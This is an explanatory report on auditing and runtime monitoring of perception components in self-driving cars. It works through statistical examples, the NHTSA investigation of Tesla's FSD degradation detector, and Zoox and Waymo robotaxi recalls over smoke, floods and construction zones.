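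The right response to a component's failure on a new input depends on the cause, which an audit report that only lists failures would hide. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three cases for a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, so the car needs to detect that it has left that domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may be missing from the training data, in which case engineers should collect more examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples. More of the same images may not help then, so engineers should look at the training method.

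New objects can also make the labelling rules obsolete. Suppose delivery robots appear on a city's pavements, and the rules for annotators mention only people, animals and vehicles. One annotator might label a robot as a vehicle while another leaves it out. If both leave it out, a detector that ignores every robot will have no recorded misses, even if its car hits one. Someone has to notice the new object, decide how the car should treat it and write a rule before auditors can calculate a meaningful miss rate for robots. The National Academies' report adds that engineers then need new data for both training and verification, and may have to change how the car plans its path.

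### Repeating an audit after an update

A model update changes the component even if the world stays the same. A new version may be just as accurate overall and still miss people whom the old one detected. The auditor therefore has to measure the miss rate again, search for new error groups and repeat any checks of the model's concepts.

Some earlier human work can be reused. If the operating domain hasn't changed, software can run the new version on the old labelled encounters, and people need to review only the cases where the two versions differ. Proofs about the controller and the certificates for object pose also remain valid, but engineers must retest whether the new network's errors stay within the bound that a proof assumes.

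Reusing a test also makes it less reliable. A version that misses slightly more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 30,000 encounters without a miss. If a team submits 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The auditor can bring that chance back down to 5% by allowing each version only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which takes about 60,000 encounters without a miss, twice as many as for a single version.

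This calculation assumes that the developers learn nothing from the test except that earlier versions failed. If they see which pedestrians a version missed, they can fix those cases without improving the detector elsewhere. The missed encounters are valuable for training, so it makes sense to release them to the developers and replace them with new ones. The auditor should replace whole batches, including the encounters the detector handled correctly, so that the test remains a random sample.

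Audit results can also stop holding without an update. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle validated under certain conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out what a change means for safety. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan their response in advance, including what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its effect and how to correct the problem. A new camera, a new country or a change in the labelling rules should lead to at least a partial audit, because a car audited only on a fixed annual date could drive for months after one of these changes before its next audit.

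Regular sampling can catch changes that nobody has noticed. In the fog example, where the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.1%, auditors could have people label 500 random encounters a month. The detector would normally miss about one of these, but about ten after the change. Investigating whenever it misses five or more would catch the change in its first full month about 98% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 200 normal months.

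With two annotators who each need a minute per encounter, this takes about 17 hours of work a month. Under a stricter limit, catching a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 with similar reliability takes about 10,000 encounters, or 333 hours. The fog may have lifted before the annotators finish.

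## Detecting in operation that perception has degraded

Monthly samples can reveal that a detector has become worse, but a car entering a fog bank needs a runtime monitor that can detect the problem within seconds. The monitor has no labels, so it must rely on indirect signs, such as an unusual image or a sudden loss of detections.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, reviewed research on such monitors. They group the inputs that cause trouble by how engineers can detect them or limit the damage:

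| Input | Example | What it means for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input that the network gets wrong | a pedestrian missed in clear daylight | nothing about the image warns the monitor |
| Object of an unknown class | a dog on the road, when no training label covers dogs | the network cannot give a right answer, so waiting for a better one is pointless |
| Familiar objects in degraded data | fog, snow, faulty pixels | removing noise or using a backup sensor may help |
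| Familiar class with an unusual look or setting | winter clothes, an overturned truck | noise removal and backup sensors do not help |
| Deliberate manipulation | black lines painted on the road to imitate a lane | needs its own monitor, because it is likely to fool general ones |

The fourth row is a little too pessimistic about the truck, because a radar or lidar may register an obstacle even if no network identifies it, though a second camera would not help.

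Ferreira and colleagues add that most research covers only detecting errors. Engineers also have to decide what the monitor must guarantee, what the machine should do after an alarm, and how to test the whole system.

### Distance from the training data

One common monitor measures how far a new image lies from the training images. Comparing pixels would be useless, because two photographs of the same street can differ in nearly all of them. The monitor uses the network's internal numbers instead:

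1. Engineers run the network on its training images and record the numbers in one of its last layers.
2. They calculate the average μ of each number and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much it typically varies.
3. In operation, the monitor measures how far the numbers *z* for each new image lie from those averages.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

In its simplest form, the distance is:

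score = √( sum over all numbers *i* of ((*zᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*) ÷ σ*ᵢ*)² )

Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers. The first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A foggy image produces 12 and 5.5. The first number is one standard deviation above its average and the second is three, so the score is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. If the two numbers follow independent bell curves, fewer than 1 in 100 training images score that high.

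A real layer has hundreds of numbers, many of which rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance, a fuller version of the formula, corrects for this so that the monitor doesn't count the same oddity many times.

The score reflects only differences that appear in the network's internal numbers. The distance will be small if the network represents a kangaroo almost like an empty road, which is the problem behind Dietterich's objection to safety proofs. The score also describes the whole image, so a child half hidden behind a bin on a clear day hardly changes it, even though the detector may well miss the child.

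### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures and causes more false alarms. Take 10,000 encounters in which the perception component fails 100 times. Suppose the monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 when the component is right and on 5 when it is wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
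|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 6 | 16 | 84 | 13 | 55% |

With a threshold of 4, the car reacts in about one encounter in six, nearly always unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 catches 34 more failures but causes 1,346 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed failure does at least 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true if the car responds to an alarm by slowing gently, but it may not be if the car brakes hard in front of a lorry.

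A monitor like this can't make up for a poor detector. With a threshold of 5, it halves the rate of unnoticed failures from 1% to 0.5%. To reduce the rate to 0.01%, it would have to catch 99 of every 100 failures, which takes a threshold of about 2.7. At that threshold, it would raise a false alarm in 63% of the encounters that the component handles correctly.

Engineers also need to test how often the monitor misses a failure, and that requires failures to test it on. If the perception component fails once in 10,000 encounters, they need about a million encounters to collect 100 failures. They can produce failures faster by adding artificial fog to recordings, but the monitor's miss rate in artificial fog may not match its miss rate in real fog.

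### Comparing a batch of images with the training data

A single dark image might just show a tunnel. Some monitors therefore collect recent inputs and test whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution as the training data. SafeML, a family of such methods for classifiers, uses several statistical distances for this. The best known, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is easy to calculate for one feature, such as contrast:

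*D* = largest difference, over all values *v*, between the share of training images at or below *v* and the share of recent images at or below *v*

Suppose 10% of the training images have a contrast of 0.3 or less, but 45% of the last 100 images do. *D* is then at least 0.35, the difference between the two percentages. If the 100 images are independent and the training set is very large, *D* exceeds about 0.14 by chance only 5% of the time, so a monitor using that threshold raises an alarm. With ten images, the threshold rises to about 0.41, and a *D* of 0.35 would not raise an alarm.

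The larger batch takes longer to collect. At ten images a second, 100 images take ten seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h covers 194 metres. The monitor can start to react sooner, because foggy images gradually replace clear ones in the batch, but it will always lag behind a sudden change.

Successive video frames are also far from independent, so ten seconds behind a grey lorry can look like a shift in the data although nothing is wrong. If engineers test 50 features separately at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false alarms per batch. Batch tests are therefore better suited to slow changes, such as a lens getting scratched over months or a hospital scanner drifting out of adjustment.

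### Predicting the component's own failures

Another kind of monitor learns from the component's past mistakes. Engineers run the component on labelled images that it didn't train on and mark each output as right or wrong. They then train a second model to estimate the probability of an error from the image or from the component's internal numbers. Ferreira and colleagues point out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so the component's own confidence score can't replace this model.

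A failure predictor estimates the right quantity, the probability of error, but it needs many examples of failure, and a good component provides few. Hu and colleagues had only about 41 errors with which to test such a monitor. The predictor may also miss a new kind of failure. If all the recorded failures happened at night, it may learn to associate errors with darkness and give a low probability of error when the low sun blinds the camera.

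Many perception errors don't affect safety, such as misjudging the position of a parked car by half a metre on the far side of the road. A monitor can therefore use recent images and the vehicle's planned actions to predict whether the whole vehicle will stay safe over the next few seconds. Ivan Ruchkin's group at the University of Florida, which also built the physically interpretable world models, works on predictors of this kind.

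Such a prediction is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the predicted chances match how often the car stays safe. Suppose the predictor gave a 90% chance of safety in 200 recorded situations, and the car stayed safe in 160 of them. The true chance is then about 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. Engineers can correct the output from 90% to 80%, or to 74% if they want to be cautious. Like a conformal error bound, the correction may fail in thick fog, when the warning is needed.

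### Rules that people can read

An auditor can interpret a rule such as "if contrast is low and detections have dropped sharply, the risk is high", but not a distance in 512 dimensions. Fuzzy logic turns such a rule into a calculation by letting a statement like "contrast is low" be partly true.

Suppose engineers decide that "contrast is low" is fully true at 0.2 or below, fully false at 0.4 or above, and changes evenly in between. At a contrast of 0.25, the statement is true to a degree of 0.75. "Detections have dropped sharply" might start to be true at a drop of 40% and become fully true at 80%. If the number of detected objects falls from eight to three, a drop of 62.5%, this statement is true to a degree of 0.56. The rule joins the two statements with "and", so its degree of truth is the smaller of the two, 0.56. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, this is high enough for the monitor to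 raise an alarm.

The log can show which rule caused the alarm and how much each part contributed. A reviewer can also find faults in the rule without any data. For example, whenever a car leaves a lit town at night, it will encounter low contrast and fewer objects at the same time, so this rule will raise a false alarm. The engineers could fix that by adding a condition about street lighting.

A readable list of rules can still be incomplete. If glare washes out one pedestrian but leaves the other seven objects and the overall contrast unchanged, this rule doesn't trigger. People also have to justify each boundary value, such as the 0.2 and 0.4, as they would any other threshold.

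### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors aims at out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue, as Guérin and others did in 2023, that this is the wrong target, because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

The difference can be large. Here is an invented test with 10,000 images:

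| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image | 400 | 100 |
| Ordinary image | 9,310 | 190 |

The component is ten times as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar image, so unfamiliarity is a warning sign. But even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise 500 alarms, 400 of them for correct outputs, and miss 190 of the 290 errors.

Even strong networks often make errors on ordinary images. In a public ranking that Ferreira and colleagues cite, the best classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was right on close to 91% of the test images. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so a perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag none of the errors.

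SMIRK's second network rejected the pyramids and the construction worker. It correctly identified both as unfamiliar, since neither was in the training data, but rejecting the construction worker made the car less safe.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, and to test them separately on each kind of problem rated likely in a safety analysis. It can still be useful to flag unfamiliar inputs that the component handles correctly. An audit in clear weather gives no evidence about performance in snow, so a fleet operator may want to know that a car is driving in snow even if it has made no mistake yet. A log entry is enough for that, but an alarm that makes the car brake should depend on the risk of an error.

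### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

Millions of cars already carry a monitor of this sort. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone, so an FSD car can't check its cameras against a different kind of sensor. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare impair the cameras, and to warn the driver.

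On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash in late June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detector the next day. In October 2024, four crash reports prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

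By then, investigators had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. They learned of seven from the press or from crash reports filed under a federal order, and of two from Tesla. NHTSA writes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

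According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla apparently doesn't claim that it would have made a difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also planned to look at six more recent incidents that may be related.

The true number of such crashes may be higher. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. An audit can't count these crashes unless their records are labelled to show that visibility was low and FSD was active.

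These documents raise concerns but do not conclude that a defect exists. NHTSA uses the term "alleged defect" for the detector's failure to notice degraded conditions and warn the driver. Bloomberg News reported in March that an engineering analysis could lead the agency to seek a recall. According to NHTSA's summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

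Nine crashes also can't show how often the detector fails, because crash reports leave out drives on which the cameras were impaired but nothing happened, and drives on which a timely warning let the driver take over. To estimate the detector's miss rate, an auditor would need a random sample of drives in glare, fog and dust, and someone to judge from the recordings when visibility became poor.

### Timing the monitor

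In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is close to a plan for auditing a runtime monitor. For each condition that makes the system hand control back to the driver, and for each level of severity, NHTSA wants to know the time:

- from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
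- from first detection to any alert to the driver
- from the alert to disengagement

It also asks what the car does before it disengages, such as braking, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

The measured delay depends on when the first interval starts. If an engineer starts the clock when the software first reports reduced visibility, a detector that takes eight seconds to detect fog and half a second to alert the driver will appear to take half a second. Someone has to watch the video to find when the fog came into view, because the log can't contain that moment if the software missed it.

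With these times, an auditor can work out whether a warning comes early enough:

distance needed = speed × (recognition time + alert time + driver's reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the system takes 1 second to recognise that perception has degraded, the alert another 0.5 seconds and the driver 2.5 seconds to react, the car travels 120 metres before the driver brakes. Stopping at 8 metres per second squared takes another 56 metres, for a total of 176. If recognition takes 10 seconds, the total is 446 metres. If the alert comes 1 second before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react cannot brake before the collision.

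These times are invented and assume an attentive driver. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks Tesla whether several public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", match what the system can do. A driver who believes that post has less reason to watch the road closely in fog and will probably take longer to react.

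Even a prompt alert fails if the driver doesn't notice it. A 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers. Evidence that drivers still respond in time is needed because the change makes the alert less conspicuous, though it could be justified, since people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

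NHTSA also asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences for two versions of the detector, along with their thresholds and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It requests a list of changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and any trade-offs that Tesla observed. A team that raises the threshold to stop needless slowing will usually miss more real cases, as in the table of thresholds above, and NHTSA could use the four counts to see how many.

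The numbers of examples matter because, if scenes with airborne dust were rare in the test, the detector could miss every one and the four counts could still look good. NHTSA also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the detector, so investigators can check what Tesla's annotators counted as fog.

The letter requests monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would let investigators calculate crash rates instead of only counting crashes. Tesla's response was due on 12 August 2026.

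### Robotaxis that drove into smoke and water

A driverless taxi can't hand over to a driver, so its software has to both recognise danger and respond safely. Three recalls between May and July 2026 involved failures at one of these two steps. Companies fill in the recall reports on NHTSA's website themselves, so each report is the company's own account of the fault.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle came to a fire in a traffic lane that nobody had closed off with cones. According to the company's report, as cited in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, the vehicle drove into the scene, then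 braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping.

The hard braking suggests the vehicle did recognise something, but late. Smoke is difficult for a monitor because it is a hazard itself and can also hide other things the car must avoid, such as a firefighter. A car that treats smoke only as image noise might try to filter it out and drive on. The consequences also go beyond a crash. A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

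In Waymo's case, perception worked. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car approaching a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood carried it into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*, 2026). An audit of the water detector would have counted this encounter as a success, and a monitor that looks for perception errors would have found no error.

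The word "potentially" may mean that the component could not determine whether the car could get through, because a car's sensors measure the surface of the water, not its depth. In that case, the safe response was to stop or turn around. The recall covers all 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow down without stopping.

On the day of the accident, Waymo began to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This first remedy narrowed the operating domain without changing perception or planning. It depends on forecasts and maps to identify the roads likely to flood, rather than on the car's ability to judge the water. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

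### Freeway construction zones and two later recalls

Waymo's next recall involves both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes those seven events to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both.

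One passenger described construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. His account doesn't establish whether the car missed the cones or detected them but rated another hazard, such as a merging lorry, as more dangerous. A car can follow exactly the same path in either case.

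After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. The Bay Area events followed within weeks. Waymo's next remedy addressed both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving higher priority to avoiding them. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, so an uncertain detection now has some effect. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software four days later.

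The problem returned in the autumn, and Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's motor vehicle department had just barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three of them separately entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. Waymo has stopped freeway driving nationwide while it works on a remedy, and says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

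AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from a small car-news site, cites filings showing that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, for a total of 11 after the summer's remedy, compared with 13 before it. We can't tell from these counts whether the remedy helped, because the fleet had grown and we don't know how many closures the cars passed safely. If cars had entered 1 closure in 1,000 before the update, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 independent approaches without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the new software was better.

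The recall for hand-directed traffic involves a different failure. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection on 8 May when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car set off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the officer's signal but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of view. Similarly, the alarm about the deer in the Apollo simulation stopped when the deer left the radar's field of view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

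| Event | Did the car recognise the hazard? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | probably late | entered the scene, then braked hard |
| Waymo, flood | yes | slowed but did not stop |
| Waymo, ramp closures in Phoenix | no | drove past the signs |
| Waymo, cones in the Bay Area | unclear, and may differ between cars | drove between the cones |
| Waymo, traffic officer | yes, until other cars hid the officer | stopped, then set off again |

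Engineers can resolve an unclear case by replaying the car's log in simulation. They first run the planning software on the original perception outputs to confirm that the simulated car also enters the closed lane. Then they add the missing closure to those outputs by hand and run it again. If the car now stays out of the lane, the fault was in perception. If it still enters, better perception alone would not have prevented the event. For the flooded road, they would have nothing to add, because the logged outputs already included the water.
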